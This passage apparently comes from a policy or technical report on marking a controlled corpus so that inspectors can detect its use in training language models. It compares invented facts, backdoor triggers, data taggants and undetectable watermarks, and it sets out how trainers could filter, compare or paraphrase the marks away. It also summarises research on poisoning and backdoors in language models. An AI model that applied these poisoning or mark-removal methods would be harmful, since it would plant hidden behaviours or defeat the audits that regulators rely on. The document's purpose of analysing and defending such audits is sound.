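To test a model, the inspector writes the fact as a plain statement (the pie comes from Argentina, its main protein is pheasant, and so on) and measures the model's loss on it. The inspector does the same for 1,000 altered statements, which replace the owner's choices with others from the same lists, such as France and turkey. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the altered statements, then

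$$z = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{true}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A strongly negative *z* means that the model has a much lower loss on the owner's version than on the alternatives. A *z* of −1.7 or lower counts as significant, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05 because the losses on altered statements roughly follow a normal distribution.

Because the owner chose at random, as in the test with a thousand random strings, an innocent model is no more likely to favour the owner's version than any other. But ranking the owner's version among 1,000 others can't give a p-value below about one in a thousand, so a stronger claim has to assume that the normal distribution holds far from its centre. An inspector could avoid that assumption by testing more of the 6.25 million pies.

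### How many documents the fact needs

The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens of public text, to which they added documents about the pie. With 256 or more documents, the result was significant at every length tested, from 100 to 500 words. A fact with four attributes left a stronger trace than a fact with one. Putting the passages inside existing documents instead of separate ones made little difference. That helps the authority, which can put them inside chemistry documents, because a trainer could discard separate documents about the pie without losing any chemistry text.

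The trace was weaker when the wording varied. It was strongest for identical copies and weakest for documents in the styles of news articles, blog posts and forum threads, although the difference shrank as the number of documents grew.

The trace also weakened when the researchers used a billion tokens of ordinary text instead of 100 million. If only the share of marked text matters, matching 256 documents in 100 million tokens would take about 2.6 million documents in a trillion tokens, 130 times as many as the whole controlled corpus contains. But the number of documents may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents compromised models to a similar degree whether the training data held 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Their documents planted a *backdoor*, a hidden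 behavior that appears only in response to a certain trigger. A backdoor may be easier to learn than four facts about a pie, so the figure of 250 may not apply to invented facts.

Scale is less of a problem for a trainer who adds the corpus late. The pie study trained each of two finished models, OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for one pass on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents of 500 words about the pie. The *z* values were −5.7 and −5.2. The controlled corpus also has about 100 million tokens, so training a finished model on it for one pass would be close to this experiment if the authority had planted 1,000 such documents in it. The green-list marks described earlier left much weaker evidence after a single pass, although the model in that experiment was smaller.

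The researchers then trained both models to answer trivia questions, and *z* weakened only slightly, to −4.6 and −4.8. They also asked the models about the pie, 100 times per question. On average the models named the right country or ingredient in 76.5% and 69.3% of their answers, while a random guess from a list of 50 would be right 2% of the time. An inspector could therefore run this test on a chatbot that shows only its answers.

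### Four marks against three filters

The paper also compares invented facts with three of the marks described earlier (random strings, copyright traps and fuzzy traps) by running the same filters over all four. The researchers inserted each mark, in a separate experiment, into 10 million tokens of public text. They had already stripped web addresses and non-English characters from this text, a routine step that would also have removed lookalike letters, which they didn't test. The 25 documents about the pie were as dense in this text as 250 would be in 100 million tokens, which is close to the number a model needed to learn the fact.

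The first filter removes repeated 50-token passages, as described earlier. The second compares whole documents and treats two as duplicates if their *edit similarity* is above 0.8. Edit similarity is the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, then subtracted from 1.

The first two are standard, but the researchers designed the third to imitate a hostile trainer. It counts how often each run of 5, 10 or 20 tokens occurs and uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to measure how surprising the run is. Runs with an unusual combination of frequency and surprise then stand out from ordinary text.

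| Mark | What the researchers inserted | Repeated passages | Near-duplicate documents | Frequency and surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 10 copies of a 10-character string, inside existing documents | Survived | Survived (similarity at most 0.29) | Found |
| Copyright trap | 25 copies of a 100-token passage, inside existing documents | About half removed | Survived (at most 0.63) | Found |
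| Fuzzy trap | 25 versions of a 100-token passage, each with 32 tokens replaced, inside existing documents | Survived | Survived | Found |
| Invented fact | 25 different documents of 100 tokens | Survived | Survived (at most 0.48) | Not found |

The first filter missed the random string because the string was so short. It missed the documents about the pie because the longest phrase they shared, "The Heritage Pie is a", occurred only five times. The second filter missed the other three marks because a short insertion hardly changes the similarity between two documents of about 300 words.

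The third filter was more effective. The researchers report that random strings and copyright traps were so unlike ordinary text that a simple classifier could pick them out. Fuzzy traps remained distinguishable even with about a third of their tokens replaced. Shilov and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned model learned a trap only weakly at that level of variation, so the owner would weaken the mark considerably and still fail to hide it. The documents about the pie fell within the range of ordinary text, so a trainer who removed them this way would also lose a large part of the clean data.

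This is the most direct comparison of the four marks, but the results for the third filter are judgments based on plotted distributions. The paper doesn't report what share of each mark the filter caught, or how much clean text a trainer would lose. The researchers call the filter a proof of concept, and a real trainer's version might work better.

The comparison also favours invented facts in one respect, because all three filters check phrasing, which the owner deliberately varied. The pie stays constant across the 25 documents, but none of the filters checked names, subjects or truth. A pie is unremarkable in a sample of web text, but it would be easy to notice among 20,000 laboratory reports.

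### The readers an invented fact misleads

An invented fact first misleads the honest readers of the corpus. A chemist who plans an experiment around a solvent that doesn't exist, for example, loses at least some time. The researchers respond to this objection by excluding high-stakes subjects such as law and medicine, and they say that what remains resembles the harmless fiction already common on the web. They also assume that the owner hides the passages from ordinary visitors to the web pages, so that only unauthorised scrapers collect them.

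These answers suit a newspaper's website better than the controlled corpus. Licensed readers receive files, not web pages, and a leaked copy contains whatever they could read. The excluded categories also include medicines, medical instruments and weapons, which are probably close to the subject of the corpus. The authority would have to choose between a harmless fact that looks out of place and one that fits in but could hurt somebody who believed it. It could tell the licensed readers which facts to ignore, but that would give the key to several hundred people, any of whom could leak it.

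A reader who knows the field might also recognise an invented fact without help, and a trainer could use software to check facts against other sources. The paper doesn't test such a filter. The filter would probably catch the invented pie, because a popular national dessert should appear in at least one Argentine cookbook. The authority can hide invented facts more easily in unpublished reports, because most of their contents appear nowhere else either. A fact check can't distinguish an invented batch of samples from a real one that the laboratory never published.

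The least harmful inventions would be details that no reader acts on, such as the name of a storage room or of a visitor at a meeting, but a model might not learn them as easily as a fact about a pie containing pheasant. The researchers tried facts about a food, a garment, an artwork and a building. The strength of the mark varied considerably between the four when there were few documents, but all were strongly significant when there were many.

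### Backdoor marks and the search for outliers

Planted associations teach a model a reaction instead of a fact. The older ones come from research on attacks against classifiers. In the usual design, the owner stamps a trigger, such as a coloured patch, on a few training pictures of various things and gives them all the same wrong label, for example "aeroplane". A model trained on these pictures labels ordinary pictures normally but labels pictures with the patch "aeroplane". The owner, who knows the trigger, can test for that reaction.

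Wrong labels make such marks easier to find, because even simple data cleaning can pick out mislabelled examples as outliers. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023), who make this point in *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, propose a mark that keeps the correct labels. The owner takes a few examples from the target class, alters them slightly so that their normal features no longer help the model classify them, and adds the trigger, which the model learns to rely on instead. For text, the trigger can be a single word or an uncommon verb tense ("will have been").

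On three text datasets, marking 1% of the examples in the target class was enough for the test to detect the mark every time, with no false positives on clean models. Tang and colleagues then looked for the marked examples with several common methods. A grammar checker found less than a 0.5% increase in errors when the trigger was a verb tense. When they ranked the training examples by the model's confidence in their labels, the least confident 1% included between 0.3% and 3.4% of the marked examples, depending on the dataset. For pictures, a network trained to recognise unusual images found at most 1.3% of the marked examples.

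A random 1% of the data would include about 1% of the marked examples, so the confidence method beat chance on five of the six datasets. It still missed more than 96% of the marks on all six. But these are general methods for finding bad data, and Tang and colleagues concede that someone with complete knowledge of the marking process could build a detector for it. They suggest further work on marks that stay hidden even from someone with that knowledge.

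Backdoor marks can also lead to false accusations. *Data Taggants* objects that their tests assume, without justification, that an innocent model hardly changes its answer when the trigger appears. On ImageNet with 0.1% of the pictures marked, the paper detected neither of two backdoor marks in any run. A third method, which aims for a smaller change in the model's scores, caught 53% of the models trained on marked pictures and wrongly accused 20% of the innocent ones.

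### Secret pictures with random labels

*Data Taggants* avoids the assumption about innocent models by using inputs that have no right answer. Each key is a picture of random noise with a label the owner picks at random. The owner never releases the keys. The owner calculates how training on a key would change a model's weights, then alters some ordinary pictures so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. The altered pictures keep their correct labels, and the changes are hard to see.

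The inspector shows the suspect model ten keys and counts how often the secret label is among its ten best guesses. With 1,000 possible labels, an innocent model has a 1% chance of this for each key. For *K* keys and *t* matches, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=t}^{K}\binom{K}{i}\,0.01^{\,i}\,0.99^{\,K-i}$$

With ten keys, the p-value is about 0.1 for one match, 0.004 for two, and about 10⁻¹⁷ for nine. In the main experiment, the researchers altered 0.1% of the ImageNet pictures. The four models trained on them matched 87.5% of the keys on average and were as accurate as models trained on clean data. When the researchers altered only 0.01% of the pictures, the models matched 5% of the keys, too few to count as evidence.

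The test also depends on the trainer's type of network and training settings, because the owner has to calculate the alterations on a model of their own, and they work best if the trainer's model is similar. When both differed, models often matched only one key in ten. The researchers accept that a trainer can weaken detection by changing either.

An earlier version of *Data Taggants* gives figures for three methods designed to find poisoned training data. The first flagged 7.7% of all pictures and 6.9% of the marked ones. The second flagged 51.2% and 48.7%, and the third 10.8% and 12.7%. Only the third did better than chance, and a trainer who used it to filter the dataset would have discarded about 11% of the pictures and kept 87% of the marked ones.

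A clustering method that treats isolated pictures as suspicious did much worse than chance. The researchers found that some clusters contained many marked pictures, because a model's features for them lie close together. The result is less reassuring than it sounds, since a method that is reliably wrong can still help locate the marks. The researchers suggest that a trainer with enough resources could inspect whole clusters by eye, which would take less work than checking single pictures, but they leave this as an open question.

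### A secret that never appears in the text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models in pre-training. The secret is now a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of up to ten tokens. The owner computes texts that push a model towards giving that response to that prompt, and adds these texts to the dataset, but not the secret itself.

The inspector enters the prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most probable continuations. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that wasn't trained on the altered texts has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of passing at each position, so five correct tokens have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which came from altered texts for four secrets. The p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵,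 and scores on standard benchmarks did not drop significantly. Training on another billion clean tokens didn't weaken the mark.

The number of altered tokens seemed to matter more than their share of the dataset, as in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. Bouaziz and colleagues say about 120,000 altered tokens are needed, although the ratios they report work out to 150,000. When the dataset grew from 5 to 20 billion tokens and the number of altered tokens stayed the same, the share of correct tokens fell only from 25% to 20%. But both are weak signals, equivalent to about one correct token in a five-token response, which has a p-value of about 0.002 on its own.

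A search for the secret in the training data finds nothing, because the full prompt and response were never there. Software that stops a model from reciting its training data doesn't help a trainer either, since the response doesn't match any training text. Bouaziz and colleagues make the stronger claim that the secret shares no run of tokens with the altered texts. Their printed example doesn't fully support this, because pieces of the response two or three tokens long recur throughout it. But a trainer without the key has no reason to search for those pieces.

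The altered texts are much easier to find than the secret, because they are gibberish. The owner of a picture can change each pixel slightly, but a token can only stay the same or become a different token. Bouaziz and colleagues did not require the texts to be readable, and a widely available quality classifier rated all of them low quality. They also measured a perplexity of 8.6, with a minimum of 6.2. These values are presumably logarithms, since a true perplexity of 8.6 would mean fluent prose, and they convert to about 5,400 and 490. The researchers acknowledge that filtering by quality or by perplexity could remove the texts, and they leave better disguises to future work.

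Deduplication might also remove many of these texts. The researchers wrote 64 texts of 256 tokens per secret, or about 16,000 tokens, so reaching 150,000 tokens for one secret means repeating each text about nine times. They don't report a test against deduplication. An owner could write more texts instead of repeating them, but that would take more computation.

For now, Bouaziz and colleagues rely on the texts being hard to find among so much other data. The controlled corpus is much smaller, so 150,000 tokens of gibberish would make up 0.15% of it, 50 times their share of the 5 billion tokens in the experiment.

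## What a trainer without the key can find, compare or rewrite

The gibberish texts in the *Winter Soldier* experiment were hidden mainly by their rarity, which makes filtering harder. A filter that looks for marks without the key runs a statistical test once on each document. Its quality depends on the share of marked documents it catches and the share of clean documents it flags by mistake.

Suppose a trainer has gathered 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 of them marked, and runs a filter that catches 90% of marked documents and flags 1% of clean ones. The filter flags 900 marked documents and 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged documents are marked. It misses the other 100 marked documents.

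Of the 10,890 flagged documents, 8% are marked, so an engineer who wanted to study the mark would have to open about twelve to find each marked one. A trainer who only wants to get rid of the marks can discard all the flagged documents and lose 1.1% of the collection.

The controlled corpus is less favourable to the authority. If 2,000 of its 20,000 documents carry the mark, the same filter flags 1,800 of them and misses 200. It also flags 180 clean documents, so 91% of what it flags is marked. That percentage is higher than before because marks are a hundred times as common.

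The trainer can estimate the filter's false-flag rate by running it on text it believes to be clean, although a rate measured on web pages may be far too low for laboratory reports. It cannot estimate the share of marks the filter catches, because that requires documents it knows carry the mark, and without the key it has none. The flagged documents alone would not show whether the filter catches 90% of the marks or 30%.

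### Misses that come together

The figure of 100 misses is an average. If each of the 1,000 marked documents has its own unrelated mark, the filter catches or misses each one independently, and the number of misses will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If all 1,000 contain the same secret string, a filter that can spot the string in one document can spot it in all of them. A 90% catch rate then means a 90% chance of missing none and a 10% chance of missing all 1,000, which still averages 100 misses.

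Which arrangement is better for the authority depends on how much marked text the inspector needs. The shared string gives a one-in-ten chance of detection whether the inspector needs 50 surviving documents or 500. Separate marks make detection almost certain if 50 documents are enough and the inspector can add up the evidence from different marks, but they give almost no chance if the inspector needs 500.

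Using several keys doesn't by itself make a filter's misses independent. Ten random strings made with ten keys have similarly high perplexity, so a perplexity filter will probably find all ten or none. An authority that wants some marks to survive should use different kinds, such as a green list in some documents and invented facts in others, because a filter that finds one kind is unlikely to find the other.

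### One document and a thousand

There is a limit on how well any filter can do. It comes from steganography, where Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a text *x* and has to decide whether it came from the source of innocent texts or from the source of texts with a hidden message. If these sources produce *x* with probabilities *P*_C(*x*) and *P*_S(*x*), the difference between them is the *relative entropy*

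$$D = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

measured in bits. It is zero if the two sources are identical. For a filter that flags a clean document with probability α and misses a marked one with probability β,

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le D$$

If the filter never flags a clean document, α is zero and the formula reduces to

$$\beta \ge 2^{-D}$$

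The limit holds for every filter, however much computing it uses. The filter in the first example, which caught 90% of marked documents and flagged 1% of clean ones, could exist only if marked and clean documents differed by at least 3.2 bits per document.

Now suppose the mark is a slight preference in wording and *D* is only 0.01 bits per document. A filter that never flags a clean document would miss at least 99.3% of the marked ones. A filter that flags 1% of clean documents could catch at most about 2.7% of the marked ones. In the collection of a million documents, that is at most about 27 marked documents among roughly 10,000 flagged. Picking 10,000 documents at random would find about ten.

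Evidence from separate documents adds up, however. If the trainer has 1,000 marked documents and their differences from clean text are independent, the total is 10 bits, and the lower limit on the miss rate falls from 99.3% to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A real test would do somewhat worse. For a slight shift of this kind, the best test with a 1% false-alarm rate would miss about 8% of marked collections. That is still a good test, even though each document reveals almost nothing on its own. In *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, Song, Kong and You criticise Cachin's definition of security because the number of samples greatly affects security, as does the difference between the distributions.

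The pooled test applies only to the collection as a whole. The trainer could be nearly sure that the corpus contains marks and still be unable to tell which documents to drop, because each document provides only 0.01 bits of information about whether it is marked.

Pooling also works poorly if the trainer can't separate marked documents from clean ones. For a slight shift, the evidence per document is roughly proportional to the square of the marked share. If 2,000 of the 20,000 controlled documents carry the mark, the whole corpus provides about 2 bits of evidence, and a test with no false alarms would miss the mark at least a quarter of the time. If all 20,000 carry it, the corpus provides about 200 bits. Marking every document therefore makes the mark much easier to detect, but the authority can probably accept this because the trainer then has no clean documents to keep.

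The sum of 10 bits also assumes that the documents share only the average shift. Documents marked with the same key may share more, such as a repeated sample number, so a thousand documents can reveal far more than a thousand times what one reveals.

But the trainer never knows the distribution of clean text exactly and has to estimate it from other laboratory reports. One laboratory's house style may differ from another's by much more than 0.01 bits, so a pooled test might mistake the house style for a mark. Ke and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with pictures. Natural pictures are so complex that no available computer could model their distribution in full, and any comparison depends on the samples at hand.

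### A watermark that no practical filter can detect

Cachin's formula limits what any filter can do, but a large *D* doesn't mean that anyone can build a filter that exploits the difference. Cryptographers usually accept a nonzero *D* as long as any program that could find the difference would take impossibly long to run. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) applies this standard to text written by a language model.

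Their definition involves a test program *T* that can send any prompts it likes to two systems. The first is always the original model, *M*. The second is either *M* again or its watermarked version, *W*, and *T* has to work out which. The watermark is undetectable if, for every test program that runs in a feasible time,

$$\left|\Pr[T^{M,M}\to 1]-\Pr[T^{M,W}\to 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

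Here λ sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. Everything except the key is public, as Kerckhoffs recommended.

Christ and colleagues treat text as a string of bits, about 17 for each token of GPT-4's vocabulary. When a model writes normally, it calculates the probability *p* that the next bit is 1, and a program draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if *u* is no greater than *p*. The watermarked version calculates *u* from the key instead. Without the key, these numbers look random, so each bit still appears to be a 1 with probability *p*. A green list, by contrast, changes the probabilities, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) shows that many existing watermarks are detectable.

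The detector has the key and can recalculate each *u*. It adds ln(1/*u*) to the score if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1−*u*)) if the bit is 0. Text written without the key scores 1 per bit on average. Watermarked text scores

$$1 + \ln 2\cdot H(p)$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the choice, which is 1 bit if both values were equally likely and nearly 0 if the model was almost certain. An even choice therefore scores 1.69 on average, while a choice with *p* = 0.99 scores only 1.06.

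If the program used the same numbers for every text, someone could find the pattern by asking the same question many times. So the model writes the opening of each text with genuine randomness until it has made enough unpredictable choices. The program then calculates the numbers for the rest from that opening and the key. The detector doesn't know where the opening ends, so it tries every possible place.

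### What the promise leaves out

The watermark is undetectable only in comparison with the model's other output. People wrote the controlled documents, so to mark them this way the authority would have a model rewrite them, and they would read like a model's work. If it rewrote 2,000 documents and left 18,000 alone, a trainer with a good detector of machine-written text could list the marked ones fairly accurately. Christ and colleagues expect such detectors to become less reliable as models come closer to human writing, but an authority shouldn't depend on that. It could have the same model rewrite all 20,000 documents and use the key on only some of them. The trainer would then learn that a machine had rewritten the corpus, but not which documents carry the mark.

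The watermark can also stay hidden only when the model has a choice of what to write. If a prompt has only one sensible answer, any change to that answer would be detectable. Christ and colleagues prove that if a watermark shows up in texts that took only *t* bits of random choice to write, someone can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially in *t*, which is feasible for a short answer but not for a long essay.

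A laboratory report falls between the two. At 17 bits per token, a 5,000-token report contains 85,000 bits, and the score of an unmarked one varies by about 292 in either direction. A marked report would need about 2,500 bits of random choice, or half a bit per token, to exceed the average by six times that amount. Explanatory passages could probably supply this, but tables of measurements could not.

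It can also be difficult to get a trained model to show the mark. With a green list, a model can pick up a general preference for certain words after certain others. It can't pick up a general habit from the watermark that Christ and colleagues propose, because continuing a new text in the right way would mean predicting the keyed numbers without the key, and the scheme's security rests on the assumption that no feasible program can do that. The model could still memorise particular marked passages, and an inspector could test for those. This partly answers a question that Kirchenbauer and colleagues left open, whether a mark can be both learnable and hidden, since in this scheme a model can learn only the marked passages themselves.

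Later designs have kept the same standard. The automaton-based paper builds an undetectable watermark from a different hard computational problem. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also requires that no efficient program can tell watermarked text from the model's ordinary output, even if it chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier responses.

### Comparing copies

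A watermark can meet that standard and still be obvious to someone with the unmarked original. The definition concerns whether a text looks like something the model could have written, and it is much easier to find where two copies differ. The word "heat" in a protocol wouldn't look suspicious by itself, but it stands out if the older copy has "warm" in the same place.

A trainer with a complete clean copy can train on it and avoid every mark in the other version without having to find any. Clean copies of the controlled corpus could come from the laboratories that wrote the reports, from readers who received them before the authority began marking, or from the authority's own archive, which it should guard as closely as the key.

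A few clean documents may also reveal how the rest of the corpus is marked, though how much depends on the scheme. In the synonym scheme described earlier, the key fixes one preferred word in each of 3,000 pairs for the whole corpus. If the trainer obtained the originals of 50 reports, every changed word would show which member of a pair the key prefers, and the trainer could apply that knowledge to all the other documents. The same originals would reveal much less about a green list chosen anew after every two tokens, since most two-token combinations in the rest of the corpus will not have occurred in the 50 reports. With the keyed numbers that Christ and colleagues use, the trainer would learn nothing useful from the originals about the marks in other documents, beyond the fact that the authority rewrites its reports.

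Comparing two copies that carry different marks can also expose the marks. Suppose the authority traces leaks by giving each licensed reader a copy made with a different key. Two readers who compare copies will find differences wherever their keys select different words. Two keys agree on about half of the synonym pairs, so the copies will differ on about 1,500 of the 3,000 pairs.

The comparison shows the readers where some of the marks are, but not which word was in the original. If they merge the two copies and choose between the differing words at random, the merged copy will follow the first reader's key on all the pairs where the keys agree and on half of the others. That is 75% of the pairs, compared with 100% in the first reader's own copy and 50% by chance. The inspector's evidence for that key is half as strong as before, so the inspector needs about four times as much text. The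 merged copy matches the second reader's key equally well, so the authority could still identify both leakers, given enough text. Cooperation between leakers, known as *collusion*, generally gets more effective as more of them take part.

Planting a different secret string in each reader's copy, as suggested earlier, makes this problem worse. If two readers compare their copies, any line that appears in only one must be a mark, and they can delete the marks from both.

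The authority could keep comparisons between copies from exposing its marks by giving every reader the same marked version, but then it couldn't trace leaks. Or it could put one mark in every copy and add a second that varies by reader. Comparing two copies would reveal only the varying mark, because the common mark is identical in both. An inspector who only wants to know whether a trainer used the corpus needs just the common mark.

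A trainer can also compare passages that appear in many documents. Laboratory reports repeat standard paragraphs, and if the same safety notice appeared word for word in 300 reports, a rewriting model would turn it into 300 slightly different versions. The variation would look odd, because laboratories don't usually reword a standard notice for each report, and the trainer would have many differently marked copies of one text. The authority would do better to leave such passages unchanged.

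### Rewriting without looking for the mark

Unlike searching and comparing, rewriting doesn't require the trainer to learn anything about the mark. A trainer can have a language model restate every document in new words, which damages a mark in the old words even if the trainer doesn't know it is there. A longer key doesn't prevent this. Ke and colleagues treat such rewriting as a matter of robustness rather than security, because the opponent disturbs the channel without knowing that it contains a message.

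Theorists have been pessimistic about how robust a mark can be. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without significantly damaging the text or picture. It argues that such watermarks are impossible, even when the detection key is secret. Christ and colleagues prove that any undetectable watermark can be removed, because someone who can query the watermarked model separately for every token can obtain unmarked text. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, this would cost about $960 for 8,000 tokens that would normally cost 48 cents.

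Both results concern attackers who can query the model that writes the marked text. A trainer who breaks the rules has a fixed set of documents and no access to the authority's model, so experiments with ordinary paraphrasing are more relevant.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, tested this with a mark meant to identify text from stolen models. They used mixture-of-experts models, which consist partly of many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. They trained three secretly chosen experts in each model to favour the words on a secret green list. They then tried to detect the mark in passages of 300 tokens, with a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of innocent texts. In one test, another model paraphrased the marked passages. In a separate test, they trained a different model on 40,000 marked texts and looked for the mark in that model's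 own writing.

| Text tested | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text, unaltered | 95.3% detected | 91.6% detected |
| Marked text, paraphrased by another model | 34.9% | 57.0% |
| New text by a model trained on marked text | 79.2% | 81.1% |

The detection rate for single passages fell from 95.3% to 34.9%, which exaggerates how much of the mark was lost. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with the same spread in each case, paraphrasing removed about half of the average signal in the OLMoE texts and about a third in the DeepSeek texts. An inspector could compensate by testing roughly four times as much text for OLMoE and a little over twice as much for DeepSeek. Paraphrased innocent text was flagged no more than 1.1% of the time, so paraphrasing didn't create false accusations.

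te Lintelo and colleagues didn't train a model on the paraphrased texts, which is what a noncompliant trainer would do. If the losses from paraphrasing and from training simply multiplied, such a model would keep something like 40% to 60% of the original signal. This is a guess, and probably a generous one for the controlled corpus, because the model in the experiment trained on nothing but marked text.

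Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, found larger losses even without paraphrasing. When they trained a model on text from a copy with a green-list watermark, the AUC for recognising the trained model's writing was 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the watermarked copy's. When the green list depended on the two preceding tokens, the trained model's AUC was only 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Sander and colleagues, by contrast, got stronger evidence by using two preceding tokens, probably because they tested their models on the marked documents themselves, where a model can draw on its memory of the passage. Xue and colleagues looked for a general habit in new text. An inspector who expects rewriting can't count on that memory, because the exact passages on the inspector's list were never in the rewritten training data.

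Rewriting also weakens marks that depend on neighbouring words. When the two preceding tokens determine whether a token is green, a green token still counts only if it and both of those tokens survive. If a paraphrase keeps 80% of the tokens, scattered at random, only about 51% of the three-token sequences survive. Keeping 70% leaves about 34%. Real paraphrases tend to change whole phrases and leave others intact, so somewhat more sequences would survive.

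### What rewriting costs the trainer

Having a model read and paraphrase the whole controlled corpus of 100 million tokens would have cost about $9,000 at the 2023 GPT-4 prices that Christ and colleagues quote. The damage to the documents is a bigger drawback than the price.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage to content when language models rewrote existing texts to insert watermarks. A trainer who rewrites texts to remove a mark faces much the same risks, since both tasks require a model to change the words and keep the meaning.

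One paper gives a passage from *A Christmas Carol* as an example of a successful rewrite, with a similarity score of 0.904 out of 1, and describes its factual content as maintained. In the original, Scrooge tells the Ghost that he may be a bit of beef, a blot of mustard, a crumb of cheese or a piece of potato. The rewrite keeps the meat, mustard and potato but omits the cheese. Most readers wouldn't mind that omission, but a model trained on a chemistry protocol with a missing ingredient would learn the wrong recipe.

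Computer code shows the effect more clearly, because tests can establish whether a rewritten program still works. In the mildest setting that Fernandez and colleagues report for code, between 59% and 92% of rewritten functions passed their tests, depending on the size of the rewriting model. With more randomness in the models' choices, the smallest model's rate fell to 16%. The largest model's rate was still 90%, but its rewrites carried no usable watermark in any setting. Its code kept working because the model had almost no choice about what to write. A trainer who accepted only rewrites that safe might also leave much of the old mark in place.

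Rewriting can also shorten documents. When a model rewrote 4,000-token extracts in one pass, the results averaged 70% of the original length because the model had begun to summarise. Working in 500-token pieces raised this to 86%. The controlled documents average 5,000 tokens, so rewriting them could lose a lot of detail unless the trainer did it carefully.

te Lintelo and colleagues also checked whether their paraphrases kept the meaning, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against the originals, while two different answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. The paraphrases clearly kept most of the content. A score of 0.63 says nothing about whether the temperatures and quantities are still right, however, and Fernandez and colleagues warn that automatic measures can't fully replace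 human judgment of quality.

Rewriting does most of its harm to numbers, names and steps, which carry little of a wording mark. The trainer can rephrase the sentences that do carry it with the least harm, so that harm protects the authority less than it seems to. Only marks in the content avoid this weakness. An accurate rewrite of a document about the Heritage Pie would still say that the pie contains pheasant, and a sample number containing a secret string would probably stay unchanged, because a careful rewriter copies numbers. The trainer would have to remove those marks by some other means.

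### Rewriting by trainers who have nothing to hide

Developers also use language models to rephrase training text for reasons unrelated to marks, such as cleaning up rough web pages or producing several versions of a valuable document. The science test that leaked into the German and English model's training data had been paraphrased. A careless trainer whose collection included a leaked controlled document could rephrase it the same way and weaken a green-list mark without knowing the mark existed.

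Later training also weakens marks. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on ordinary text and measured detection at a 5% false-positive rate. The best of the earlier methods they tested still detected 48% of the models' texts after 300 steps and 23% after 1,500. Their own method, designed to resist this loss, detected 70% after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500. te Lintelo and colleagues used a stricter false-positive rate of 1% and still detected 60% and 66% of texts after 1,000 steps, so the rate of loss depends heavily on the kind of mark. Adapting a finished model to a new task is routine and would not look suspicious.

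A faint mark therefore isn't evidence that the trainer tried to remove it, unless the trainer's records show that it rewrote only the controlled documents.

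## Proving a finding without giving away the mark

Suppose an inspector tests a finished model and finds a trace of the mark, with a p-value of one in a billion. The trainer denies having used the controlled corpus and asks to see the marking method, the key and the marked documents. The request is fair because outsiders can't check a p-value from a secret test for a secret mark, and a government facing sanctions won't take the inspector's word for it.

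But a trainer who gets all this can filter the mark out of every later training run, and choosing a new key doesn't help with copies that have already leaked. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes the same dilemma for watermarks in chatbot text. Attackers can use a published key to remove the watermark, but if the operator keeps the key private, nobody else can tell whether the operator ran the detector honestly.

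Disclosing a mark also spoils it as evidence against later models. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* imagines that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", another name from the list, because so many web pages mention Harry Potter. A disclosed string or invented fact would likewise reach models that weren't trained on the marked data through other pages that repeat it, as a published canary string can.

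### What the test itself reveals

An inspector can give the mark away just by testing for it, before accusing anyone. Many developers let outsiders use their models only through an API, a service that runs on the developer's own computers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the model's owner therefore receives every test prompt in plain text. The owner may promise not to keep the prompts, but according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the tester then has to trust the owner not to change its policies and trust everyone who handles the data to follow them without error. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites the same worry in ordinary testing as the reason testers gave OpenAI's o3 model only the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark,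 and not the fully held-out ones.

How much a query gives away depends on the mark. To measure a model's loss on a secret string, the inspector has to send the string. The keys in *Data Taggants* are the pictures that the inspector shows to the model. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* can test for invented facts with ordinary questions, but asking about the invented Heritage Pie means naming it. Green lists reveal the least, because the inspector sends the marked documents and keeps the key. The trainer learns only which documents carry the mark, and learns nothing if they all do.

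Decoys don't hide the mark from a trainer who has the corpus. In the rank test, the inspector sends the real string along with 999 that nobody inserted. The trainer can search the corpus for all thousand and find the only one that occurs there. A trainer without the corpus can't tell which string is real, but couldn't use the mark anyway.

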